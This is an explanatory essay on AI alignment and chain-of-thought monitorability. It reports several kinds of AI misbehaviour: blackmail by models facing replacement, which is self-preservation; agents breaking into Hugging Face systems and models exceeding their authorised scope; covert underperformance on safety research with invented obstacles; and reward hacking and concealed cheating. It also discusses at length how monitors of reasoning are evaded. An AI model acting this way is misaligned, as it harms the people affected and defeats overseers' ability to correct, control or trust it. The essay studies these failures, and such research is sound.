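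He is unsure how likely any of this is. Developers could train agents on such questions, and software could monitor their written reasoning for signs of trouble. As of September 2025, he had found no experiment that tested the idea directly. The closest was a 2024 study by Lucassen and colleagues, which examined whether GPT-4-era models returned sensibly from a subgoal to the goal it served. The argument identifies a way for a well-trained agent to go wrong, but gives little basis for estimating how likely that is.

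### What agents did in 2025 and 2026

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), makes a distinction that helps to sort the recent failures. "Goal alignment" is whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal it receives, which includes knowing whose instructions take priority. "Value alignment" is whether it keeps to good principles when its objectives are unclear or conflict, or when it is in an unfamiliar or hostile situation. A written goal helps mostly with goal alignment, though the two overlap because an agent often has to understand people's values to work out what they meant.

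In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments on what it called agentic misalignment. It gave 16 models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email. In the best-known scenario, the agent had a harmless written goal, such as promoting American competitiveness. It then read that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon with a system that had a different goal. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

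Most of this looks like success at goal alignment and failure at value alignment, because being replaced would have stopped the agent from pursuing its goal. Herd's 2025 essay accordingly treats the study as evidence that an agent may pursue the goal people gave it by terrible means, which is a different danger from the one he raises. But many models still resorted to blackmail in another version where the replacement would have had the same goal, which the written goal can't easily explain. Blackmail became less common, but didn't stop, when Anthropic added instructions not to endanger people or use personal information as leverage. That counts against Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's suggestion that a rule such as "Do not harm humans" would keep an agent within limits.

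The scenarios were artificial. Anthropic deliberately left the agents few other ways to avoid replacement, and at the time it knew of no such behaviour in real use. When it asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, the model blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those where it concluded it was in a test. The headline rates therefore show that a harmless written goal isn't enough to prevent blackmail, but they don't predict how often an office agent will attempt it.

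In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's report, "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration" (August 2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

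Pachocki treats the incident as a failure of values to generalise. The agents respected one boundary they had learned, which was not to trick people into helping them, but they crossed others, against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them in other settings. METR's finding suggests that goal alignment failed too, since OpenAI had set the agents an exercise and they put a great deal of effort into investigating the scorer. Critics of reinforcement learning would expect this from models that have practised getting high scores, although the incident alone can't show where the agents' interest in the scorer came from.

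The attack also raises a problem for the safeguards proposed by Herd and by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. Separate copies of a model can check one another only if they stay independent, and more than half of these copies joined the attack. The incident doesn't refute Herd's design, because his reviewers would see only a plan, but it shows that developers have to enforce the separation. Readable text also didn't lead to quick detection. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI traced it to its agents only on 20 July, according to its technical report of August 2026.

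In late September, Reuters reported, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Keeping to that scope is a basic part of goal alignment, and developers can state the limit in plain words. The report gave no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell whether the model was worse than its predecessors or OpenAI had become stricter. Three weeks earlier, Pachocki had described GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. That may be true, since GPT-6.1 is a later model, but improvements in one model evidently don't guarantee good behaviour in the next.

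Pachocki's description of how companies train for alignment helps explain these failures. One method is to have an AI judge compare a model's actions with a written set of principles and reward the actions that fit. This works well on average but is unreliable in situations the judging didn't cover. Another method builds on the good characters a model has learned from its training text, as the persona selection model describes. Pachocki warns that enough later training on very hard objectives can teach such a model to twist its good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal. He thinks this probably happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model. Such an agent could repeat its written goal accurately while justifying actions that defeat the goal's purpose.

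### Whether easier alignment helps criminals

Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, argues that a method that makes it easier to align AI with people's intentions, as written goals might, also makes it easier to align AI with harmful intentions. More people would then build harmful systems, and the method would probably do more harm than good overall. Readable plans could even encourage criminals. For example, a group that wanted a biological weapon might hesitate to trust an opaque system but feel safer with one whose thoughts it could check.

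Yum doubts that companies could restrict the technology to responsible users, because hackers steal software and dishonest people pass background checks. He also doubts that companies can make models refuse reliably, since people keep finding ways around refusals. He adds that some harms are irreversible and that criminals ignore regulators, while benefits such as better cancer diagnosis take continuing effort and need regulators' approval. He admits that this part of his case is speculative, and he doesn't conclude that people should avoid language agents altogether.

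Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, agrees that misuse is a serious risk but thinks Yum makes the wrong comparison. Yum weighs good uses of AI against bad ones, but many of these, such as cancer detection and surveillance, will arrive whether or not anyone solves alignment. An alignment method should be judged by how much it changes each outcome compared with AI development without it. Yum also leaves out loss of control, the catastrophe that the method is supposed to prevent. If written goals cut the chance of losing control from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, they would have to raise the chance of an equally bad misuse by more than 8 percentage points to do net harm.

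Yum argued that misaligned systems are often harmless, citing examples such as a translation program that garbles a name. Kirk-Giannini replies that people who fear misalignment are thinking of capable agents that skilfully do something nobody intended. The Hugging Face attack two years later was closer to that kind of case. Kirk-Giannini's method of comparison is right, but he doesn't estimate how much misuse would increase, so the result of the comparison is still unclear.

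The evidence that written goals work only imperfectly makes the balance slightly worse. Criminals can benefit from an agent that obeys nine times in ten, because a failed attempt at fraud does them little harm, but a developer who wants to prevent a catastrophe needs far greater reliability. Partial success at alignment could therefore give criminals much of what they want before it does much to protect everyone else.

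### How human-like safe motives need to be

Some people think the failures of written goals point to a deeper problem. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods will give a superintelligent system strange, inhuman motives, and that this will be fatal. On this view, an agent's friendly English sentences are weak evidence of what a much more capable version would do.

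Carlsmith, whose estimate Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini used, finds the concern less worrying than Yudkowsky and Soares do. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he agrees that alien motives would be a serious problem in a system that judges every action by its long-term results and pursues the best result as hard as it can. Even human-like motives with a small flaw would be dangerous in such a system, because extreme effort would magnify the flaw. But he denies that developers need to build such a system. He is thinking mainly of AIs with intermediate ability, which could help people make later systems safe.

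Suppose an agent has a preference for tidy file names that no human shares. The preference is harmless if the agent also does the task it receives, stops when told to, and won't break into other people's computers. It becomes dangerous if the agent is willing to do anything for tidier files. On Carlsmith's view, developers can aim for the narrower target of an agent that reliably refuses certain actions, whatever else it values, instead of having to reproduce the whole of human morality in it.

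This fits language model agents well, since people can write both the task and its limits in ordinary words, and instruction-following is a similarly modest target. But following instructions still requires a kind of reliability that agents haven't shown. Hundreds of the Hugging Face agents attacked another company's systems, apparently trying to learn how a test was scored, and nothing in METR's findings suggests that they had an ambitious long-term goal.

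## Whether an agent's written reasoning shows what it is doing

Most of what investigators know about the Hugging Face agents' aims comes from the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. In *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, said the group had relied heavily on this text in its own investigation of the attack. Much of an agent's planning now happens in its weights, so this text is the closest thing many agents have to the readable plans that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were counting on.

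### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Nearly all language models are transformers, which process each token through a fixed stack of layers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* says the newest models have around 100 layers. Each layer passes long lists of numbers to the one above, and the top layer produces the probabilities for the next token. The network can also use the numbers it computed for earlier tokens, but each layer can use only results from the layers below it, so a chain of steps that each depend on the last can go up the stack only once. To continue from a result at the top, the software has to turn it into a token and feed that token in at the bottom.

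Suppose a task needs S steps, each depending on the one before, and the network has L layers that each perform one step. The reasoning then has to pass through text at least this many times, where the brackets mean rounding up:

⌈S/L⌉ − 1

A model with 100 layers has to write down intermediate results at least nine times to complete a task of 1,000 steps, but it can complete a task of 80 steps without writing any. Nobody can count the steps in a real office job, and a layer can do many things in parallel, so the formula illustrates the argument but can't be used to predict how much an agent will write.

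The safety argument also depends on people being able to read the text. This premise is less secure, because nothing in the architecture requires the tokens to be plain English. The argument is also limited to results that the task needs, which may not include the agent's motive. Mowshowitz compares the agent to a revolutionary who knows the secret police will read their notebook, but can still use it for train times without writing down what the trains are for.

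### Working that the task needs, and explanations added afterwards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave the model a programming job and a secret second task, which was to solve a maths problem and hide the answer in its code. They chose problems that take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. A monitor, which is another model that checks the record for misbehaviour, detected the hidden maths every time it could see both the reasoning and the actions. Astra couldn't solve the problem without writing out its reasoning, and it couldn't disguise that reasoning as something else.

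In another test, the model's written reasoning looks more like an explanation added afterwards. Researchers made a controlled change to some health questions that shifted Astra's answers. But its written reasoning seemed to make an independent case for each answer, so a reader would struggle to tell that the change had mattered. Claude's account of carrying the one was also an explanation of this kind.

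Faithfulness is how far the written reasoning states the considerations that produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a reader can detect or predict a particular kind of behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, defines monitorability in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) as the extent to which monitors can catch a system.

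An agent's written reasoning can be incomplete and still be useful to a monitor. Suppose an agent can't repair a program and writes "Remove the failing test, then finish." It doesn't mention the cause, which is that its training rewarded passing tests by any means, and it may have no access to that fact. But a monitor can still read the plan and stop the agent. Completely faithful reasoning would be of little use to a monitor, however, if it were in a shorthand nobody else understood.

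### Experiments with hints

In April 2025, Anthropic gave two models test questions with hints about the answers. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

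At these rates, written reasoning can't be relied on for a full account of a single answer, but a monitor watching an agent gets many chances to spot a bad plan. If an agent had a 25 per cent chance of revealing a bad plan at each of ten steps, a reader would see it at least once about 94 per cent of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94). This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but whatever leads a model to leave something out once may lead it to do so every time.

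In Anthropic's second experiment, researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers instead of writing that they had used the hints. This is more worrying than the first result because a reader can allow for a gap in the reasoning but may be misled by a plausible false argument.

Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argued in July 2026 that checking for a mention of the hint is too strict, since a hint can shape the written steps without being named. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed this check were faithful by other measures.

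Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, set out a broader way to test models. Some of their tests change something in the agent's situation, as Anthropic's hints did, and ask whether a monitor can tell that it mattered. Others use problems with few possible solutions and ask whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took. The rest ask it to predict a property of the result, such as whether the agent cheated on a programming task. The score combines two rates:

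g-mean² = (share of real cases caught) × (share of innocent cases cleared)

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) scores a monitor by multiplying the share of cheating it catches by the share of honest work it clears. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of cheating and clears 80 per cent of honest work scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions. Guan and colleagues consider monitoring the reasoning a promising approach but warn that it may not survive changes in training or further scaling.

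### How training can spoil the text

Punishing a model for writing that it plans to cheat can teach it to hide the plan. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on programming tasks where a model could pass the tests by cheating. A second model read the first model's reasoning and lowered the first model's score if it found a plan to cheat. The first model cheated less at first, but with more training it kept cheating and stopped writing about it.

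Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing the tests and loses 1 point if its written reasoning shows a plan to cheat. On a task too hard for it to solve honestly, it scores 0 if it fails honestly or cheats openly, but 1 if it cheats without writing down the plan. Training therefore reinforces both cheating and leaving the plan out of the written reasoning.

Developers can make this mistake unintentionally. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic accidentally trained some models on their reasoning, and suggests this may be why earlier Claude models had more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's did. Even a developer who never grades the reasoning has to grade the model's messages, and because the same weights produce both, this training can also change the reasoning. Pachocki gives this as one reason monitorability has declined, since a modern agent's reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages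 to people, other AIs and tools.

Written reasoning can also drift away from ordinary English even when nobody is trying to hide anything. AISI found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than its predecessors. Its reasoning is generally still understandable, but it contains more phrases with no clear meaning, and some early evidence suggests it becomes less readable in the later turns of a long job.

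Astral Codex Ten points out that thousands of agents can write millions of pages, so developers have to rely on AI monitors to read them, and the monitors make mistakes. In a simulated security test reported by Exame, AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra, a later OpenAI model, look for violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19 per cent of them when it saw only the actions and 51 per cent when it could also read the full reasoning. OpenAI hasn't published the number of cases or an explanation. Perhaps the monitor accepted excuses in the reasoning, and AISI warns that models from one family may have the same blind spots. The result contradicts the usual finding that monitors do better with more text, so the test needs repeating with monitors from other companies. AISI couldn't easily do that, because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning.

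### Reasoning that never becomes text

A developer can also remove the need for text by changing the network. In a looped transformer, a design also known as recurrent depth, the output of a block of layers goes back into the same block as numbers, several times over, before the network produces a token. If the block has B layers and runs r times, and the network has A other layers, the longest chain of steps between tokens grows from A + B to:

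A + rB

With 60 ordinary layers and a block of 40 that runs three times, the limit rises from 100 steps to 180. The 1,000-step task from earlier then has to pass through text at least five times instead of nine. If there is no limit on how many times the block can run, the minimum is zero, and the argument that the task must pass through text no longer applies.

A list of thousands of numbers circulates in the loop. Researchers call this "neuralese", a word that Mint's *Caution* traces to a 2017 study by Jacob Andreas and colleagues of how two AI agents could communicate in numbers. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, so turning a result into text loses much of the detail. Looping avoids that loss and also saves money. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones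 with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power.

Days before Astra's release, The Information reported that OpenAI had used this technique in part of the model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Pachocki replied that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, Astra still has to write out most long reasoning, and the loop's effect is similar to adding layers.

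Several critics were reassured about Astra but not about what might follow. Greenblatt's main fear was that OpenAI would scale the technique up until the model did nearly all its reasoning in numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. A developer that limits looping gives up some efficiency and can be undercut on price by rivals that don't.

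Researchers had tried to prevent such a race. In July 2025 about 40 of them, including staff at OpenAI and Google, published a position paper, "Chain of Thought Monitorability", which described the readable text as a new but fragile opportunity for safety. It argued that the text is likely to be informative because some tasks can't be done without it and models tend to reason in writing even when they don't have to. The paper asked developers to measure monitorability and consider it when choosing how to train and build models. People on both sides of the argument over Astra had helped to write it (TNW, 2026).

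### What OpenAI and AISI found in Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, states that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is because Astra can do more without writing anything and can control what it does write.

The second ability is new in OpenAI's models. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced a test that gives a model a problem and an instruction about its reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Most of the 13 models tested followed the instruction less than 10 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. When told to avoid "XOR", GPT-5.2 wrote it several times, noted the mistake, and then wrote it four more times. The Decoder gives the top score as 36.1 per cent, but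 Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* gives it as about 15.4 per cent.

Six months later, Astra could write its reasoning in alternating capital and small letters while solving a physics problem. When given a history question and told to think about something else, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly.

| Measurement | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
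|---|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about its reasoning (750 to 1,250 tokens long) | OpenAI | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed instructions about its reasoning | AISI | 48% | 93% |
| 50% time horizon on maths problems with no written reasoning | AISI | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate wrong answers caught by a monitor reading only the reasoning, when the model was told to avoid detection | OpenAI | nearly 100% | below 11% |

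The third row is the most relevant to the necessity argument because it measures how much a model can do before it has to write. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its score. AISI also had limited time and didn't test whether Astra actually evades monitors.

OpenAI compared Astra's reasoning with Sol's in two kinds of test. When researchers did nothing to encourage concealment, Astra's reasoning was still less informative, mostly because there was less of it. Most of the gap closed when they compared reasoning of the same length, but it remained in the health questions and in a test of destructive actions, which are among the behaviors it is most important to monitor.

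In the other tests, researchers encouraged or instructed Astra to evade monitors. In one, they told it to attack a decoy system. A monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack until the researchers mentioned the monitor to Astra. Astra then wrote much less reasoning, and none for some successful attacks, although nobody had asked it to hide anything. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every attack.

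Deliberate failure is harder to catch, because a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model knew the right one. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, instructions to underperform lowered accuracy from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. The first layer of OpenAI's working monitoring system caught almost none of this underperformance in either model, even with the full record. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect secret underperformance by Astra. This is a serious gap because developers use such tests to decide whether a model is safe to release.

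OpenAI stresses that most of these results come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors, and that Astra respects security limits more often than Sol. It also found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and suggests that evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need no written reasoning. Mowshowitz objects that an agent can write out the harmless parts of a harmful task and leave out only the incriminating ones. The maths experiment doesn't rule this out, because the secret task consisted entirely of the irrelevant maths that the monitor was looking for. Sabotaging a program, by contrast, may need only the same kind of reasoning as ordinary programming.

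### Why monitorability fell

OpenAI attributes the decline mainly to greater intelligence. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning, and quite confident that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Mowshowitz doubts that greater intelligence is the whole explanation. Given Astra's general ability, he would have expected it to manage 5-to-9-minute maths problems without written working, but it manages 31-minute ones. The March study had also found that reinforcement learning reduces a model's control over its reasoning, whereas Astra's control increased during that training. He hopes OpenAI is wrong, because a specific mistake would be easier to reverse than a side effect of intelligence.

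If Pachocki's figure is right, looping alone probably doesn't explain the jump either. Depth would have at most doubled since GPT-4, while the increase over Sol, a much more recent model, is almost ninefold. But problem length in minutes doesn't have to rise in proportion to depth, so this is only a rough check.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on 10 November 2026, reports that models that predict text better before any further training can do more without writing out their reasoning, as can models with some kinds of architectural change. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.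 However, Inc. Russia reports that in some of the study's tests, models with more control were no better at evading monitors.

Outsiders can check little of this. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who led the 2025 position paper. Korbak had been investigating why Astra's control had increased. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute OpenAI's account.

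### Evidence since Astra's release

The strongest objection to the Astra tests was that researchers had told the model to misbehave, but OpenAI later found a case where it misbehaved without being told to. Its staff noticed that Astra was abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist when it did safety research. In most of these sessions the reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment, according to the company's report as quoted in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

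OpenAI then gave Astra matched programming tasks, describing some as safety research and others as capabilities work. Astra met about 10 per cent of the hidden marking criteria on the safety tasks and 16 per cent on the capabilities tasks. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence of strategy, and thought a simpler explanation was that the model treated the tasks as suspicious but avoided refusing openly. That is plausible, and less alarming than deliberate sabotage. But someone reading Astra's reasoning couldn't have told the two apart, and monitoring is supposed to help make that distinction.

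OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. As quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. Monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. On 2 December, AISI wrote that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, based on its own pre-release tests. OpenAI has said it won't accept a decline in monitorability beyond a certain limit, which it hasn't specified, without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

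### Keeping the text readable, or reading the network instead

Some of the loss may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this with mutual information:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

C is the reasoning, Y is the output, and H is the uncertainty about the output, first without the reasoning and then with it. If the reasoning lets a reader narrow eight equally likely answers to two, the uncertainty falls from 3 bits to 1, so the reasoning provides 2 bits. No monitor takes part in this training, so the model gets no practice at fooling one. Bakker and Anwar tried the training on three models whose reasoning had become less informative for different reasons, including training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. However,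 the measure can't distinguish a false argument for answer B from the real reason, because both predict answer B equally well.

Developers could also use a smaller model that reasons at greater length. Inc. Russia reports that in earlier OpenAI research such a model sometimes matched a stronger one that wrote little reasoning, and was easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more computing power, so a company would bear an extra expense for safety, called an alignment tax, on every request.

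The alternative is to read the network's internal numbers. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that turns the numbers h at some layer into a probability that, for example, the model is deceiving someone:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Researchers fit a probe's parameters, w and b, to examples where they already know the answer. The probe doesn't depend on what the model writes, and in principle it also works on looped reasoning. More detailed tracing can show that a model's explanation is false, as it did with Claude's account of how it adds numbers.

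A probe, however, detects only what it was built to detect. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack learned from the agents' written reasoning that the agents were trying to work out how the test was scored. A probe for theft or deception would not have revealed this, and nobody would have thought to build one for attempts to work out the scoring. OpenAI is working on monitors that use internal activity, but according to Mowshowitz, it has no promising substitute yet for reading the text.

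## How other routes to AGI compare

Agents' written reasoning has become less informative, but several rival designs for AGI would produce no written reasoning at all. Their goals would be formulas or learned numbers instead of sentences. Researchers have also proposed designs chosen mainly for safety, which would keep more of the work readable than today's agents do. Some of these designs would include language models.

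### Planning with a learned model of the world

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta in late 2025 to start AMI Labs in Paris. He thinks text carries too little information about the physical world for a language model to reach human-level intelligence. AMI wants to build what LeCun calls a world model instead, a network that predicts how a situation will change, including as a result of the system's own actions (Smith, 2025).

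A network could learn this by predicting the next frame of a video pixel by pixel. But many details are unpredictable and don't matter, such as leaves moving behind a parked car. A model that tries to generate all of them can waste most of its capacity, as i-SCOOP explains. LeCun's method, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), instead compresses each situation into a list of numbers and predicts the next list. Training reduces this error:

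error = ‖s₂ − f(s₁, a)‖²

Here s₁ and s₂ are the compressed situations before and after action a, and f is the network's prediction. The compression can drop the leaves because they don't help with prediction, but it can also drop everything. If every situation is compressed to the same numbers, the error is zero even though the network has learned nothing. According to French Tech Journal, such problems have made these systems "notoriously fragile", but LeWorldModel, a 2026 paper from LeCun's team, might change that.

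The system's goals are in a separate cost module, which LeCun described in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. A planner uses the world model to imagine sequences of actions and picks the one with the lowest total cost:

total cost = Σₜ [I(sₜ) + C(sₜ)]

Developers build in the intrinsic cost, I, and the system can't change it. The critic, C, learns to estimate future intrinsic cost. For example, a household robot might simulate clearing a table by carrying each plate or by tipping everything into a bin. A built-in cost for broken objects would favour carrying the plates.

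LeCun considers built-in objectives a safety advantage, because the system can act only to reduce its costs. But developers have to define those costs using numbers the network learned on its own, or train another network to recognise harm in those numbers. The planner will also exploit any gap in the definition. If the cost rises when the robot's cameras show an unhappy face, the robot can keep the cost low by turning its cameras to the wall. The system that flipped the Lego brick exploited the same kind of gap.

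AMI raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of about $4.5 billion, according to Sacra's *AMI Labs*. Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* reports that the company is focusing on drones, robotaxis and other autonomous machines. General intelligence is a later goal. In an interview reposted by Celebs Over 50 as *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion to Build AI*, LeCun said AMI would begin with partners such as Toyota and Samsung and eventually build a "universal world model" for any industry.

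### Learning from experience instead of from people

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, think the main limitation of language models is that they learn from people. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that a system trained to imitate the thinking of an earlier century would have learned that century's physics, including its mistakes. To correct those mistakes, people had to make predictions, run experiments and see what happened, and an AI would have to do the same to go beyond human knowledge.

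Their agents would act and learn in one continuous stream lasting months or years. A reinforcement learning agent typically tries to maximise its total future reward, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps later counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

Sutton and Silver want the rewards to come from measurements of the world, not from people's opinions of the agent's answers. If a user asks to get fitter, a network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked into a single score. The user's reports of how satisfied they are would be used to gradually adjust how the network combines them. But the agent learns from the score, not from the goal as the user stated it, so it might learn to raise the step count by getting the user to shake their phone. Sutton and Silver say users can correct a bad reward bit by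 bit as they notice problems. That works only while users can see the mistakes and undo them. Sutton and Silver accept that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods. They also expect agents to find more efficient ways to think than human language, so people would probably struggle to read the agents' reasoning.

Kahn (2026) reported in January, in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, that Silver had left to found Ineffable Intelligence. The company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5.1 billion, according to Aesop Academy (2026). Its investors describe an extreme version of the idea. Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, "No pre-training. No imitation." Index Ventures, in *The Superlearner*, expects the system eventually to rediscover language, science and mathematics for itself. NVIDIA is helping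 to design the computing infrastructure. The investors' hopes aren't evidence that the approach works.

A system that starts with no human data won't pick up human prejudices. But it also won't know, as any language model could work out, that shaking a phone to raise its step count doesn't fulfill a request to get fitter.

### A design based on the brain

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, expects AGI to come from algorithms like the brain's. He wants to know how to make such a system safe before somebody else builds one, and isn't trying to build it himself.

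*The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an article in Asterisk, explains the brain's two parts in Byrnes's account. One learns almost everything from experience, rather as a neural network does. The other, the steering subsystem, is mostly hardwired and supplies the goals and rewards that shape the learning. The learning part contains a world model, which proposes possible thoughts and plans, and a critic, which estimates how good each one is. In reinforcement learning, a standard rule for correcting a critic is:

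δ = r + γV(new) − V(old)

V is the critic's estimate of a situation's value, r is the reward, and δ is how far the estimate should move. Suppose a child reaches for a hot pot, and the critic values the situations before and after at zero. If the burn produces a reward of −10, then δ is −10, and grabbing the pot becomes much less attractive. Next time, the world model can generate a plan that uses oven mitts, which the critic rates higher because the predicted result is soup without pain.

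Innate rewards don't fully determine what a person ends up wanting. For example, no gene specifies a wish to win a cooking competition. Similarly, the developers of a brain-like AGI could read every line of its reward function and still not know which goals the system would learn from it. Those goals, and the system's thoughts about them, would be patterns in a network rather than text that developers could read.

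*Foom & Doom 1*, an essay by Byrnes, predicts that superintelligence will come from this kind of system rather than from larger language models. His main reason is a more demanding version of the continual learning problem. Over 30,000 years, people invented farming, mathematics and the modern economy without training data from outside. In the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026), he imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for thousands of years. He thinks they would not make comparable progress, because each new field builds on earlier ones and the accumulated knowledge would soon exceed what a model can learn from its prompt.

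A reader suggested that an agent might need only very good notes. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which clever people from a century before linear algebra existed work one after another, each for a single hour, leaving notes for the next person and never returning. He thinks they would never invent linear algebra, because nobody can absorb a dozen new concepts and extend them within an hour. This is a good argument that there is a limit to what an agent with only a notebook can do. It doesn't show that a language model whose weights keep changing has the same limit, and nobody can run the sealed-box experiment.

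As of early 2026, Byrnes was still working out how human kindness and other social instincts arise from the brain's rewards, and what this implies for an AGI's rewards. He knows of no reward function that would make a brain-like AGI safe. He also keeps some of his ideas about how to build such an AGI private, because he doesn't think the world is ready for it.

### A predictor with no goals of its own

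Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, wants to avoid giving the central system any goals. LawZero, the nonprofit he launched in June 2025, is developing what he calls Scientist AI. Its central component, the Predictor, is a network that estimates the probability that a statement is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives a formal argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor.

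The data for Scientist AI would record who claimed what. A language model learns to continue a press release that calls a drug safe. Scientist AI would instead receive the record "On 3 May the manufacturer claimed that the drug is safe" and treat "The drug is safe" as a separate statement whose truth is unknown. The press release would then be evidence about both the drug and the manufacturer. Likewise, a story in which a character fights to stay alive would be evidence about people, not an example for the system to follow.

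For hard questions, a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, much as a chain of thought does. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true and averages over them. For a mathematical conjecture, the statements might be the steps of a possible proof, and a person could read them alongside the answer.

Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. Bengio and colleagues argue that it therefore has no reason to learn manipulation, and that serious harm would require many of its answers to be wrong in a coordinated way. As a rough illustration, suppose a disaster needs 20 answers to be wrong in matching directions, and each has a one in ten chance of accidentally erring that way. If the errors are independent, the chance of all 20 is one in 10²⁰. Their more general proof assumes that such patterns of error are rare among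 networks before training, and that nothing in the training favours them.

Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software asks the Predictor how much the answer would raise the risk of harm:

excess = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))

Here p is the probability of harm if the system gives the answer and q is the probability if it withholds it. If p is 5 per cent and q is 1 per cent, the excess is about 1.65, and a system with a threshold of 1 would withhold the answer. It would also withhold an answer that raised the risk from one in a million to one in 100,000, because the formula compares odds. Developers would have to choose the threshold carefully to keep the system useful.

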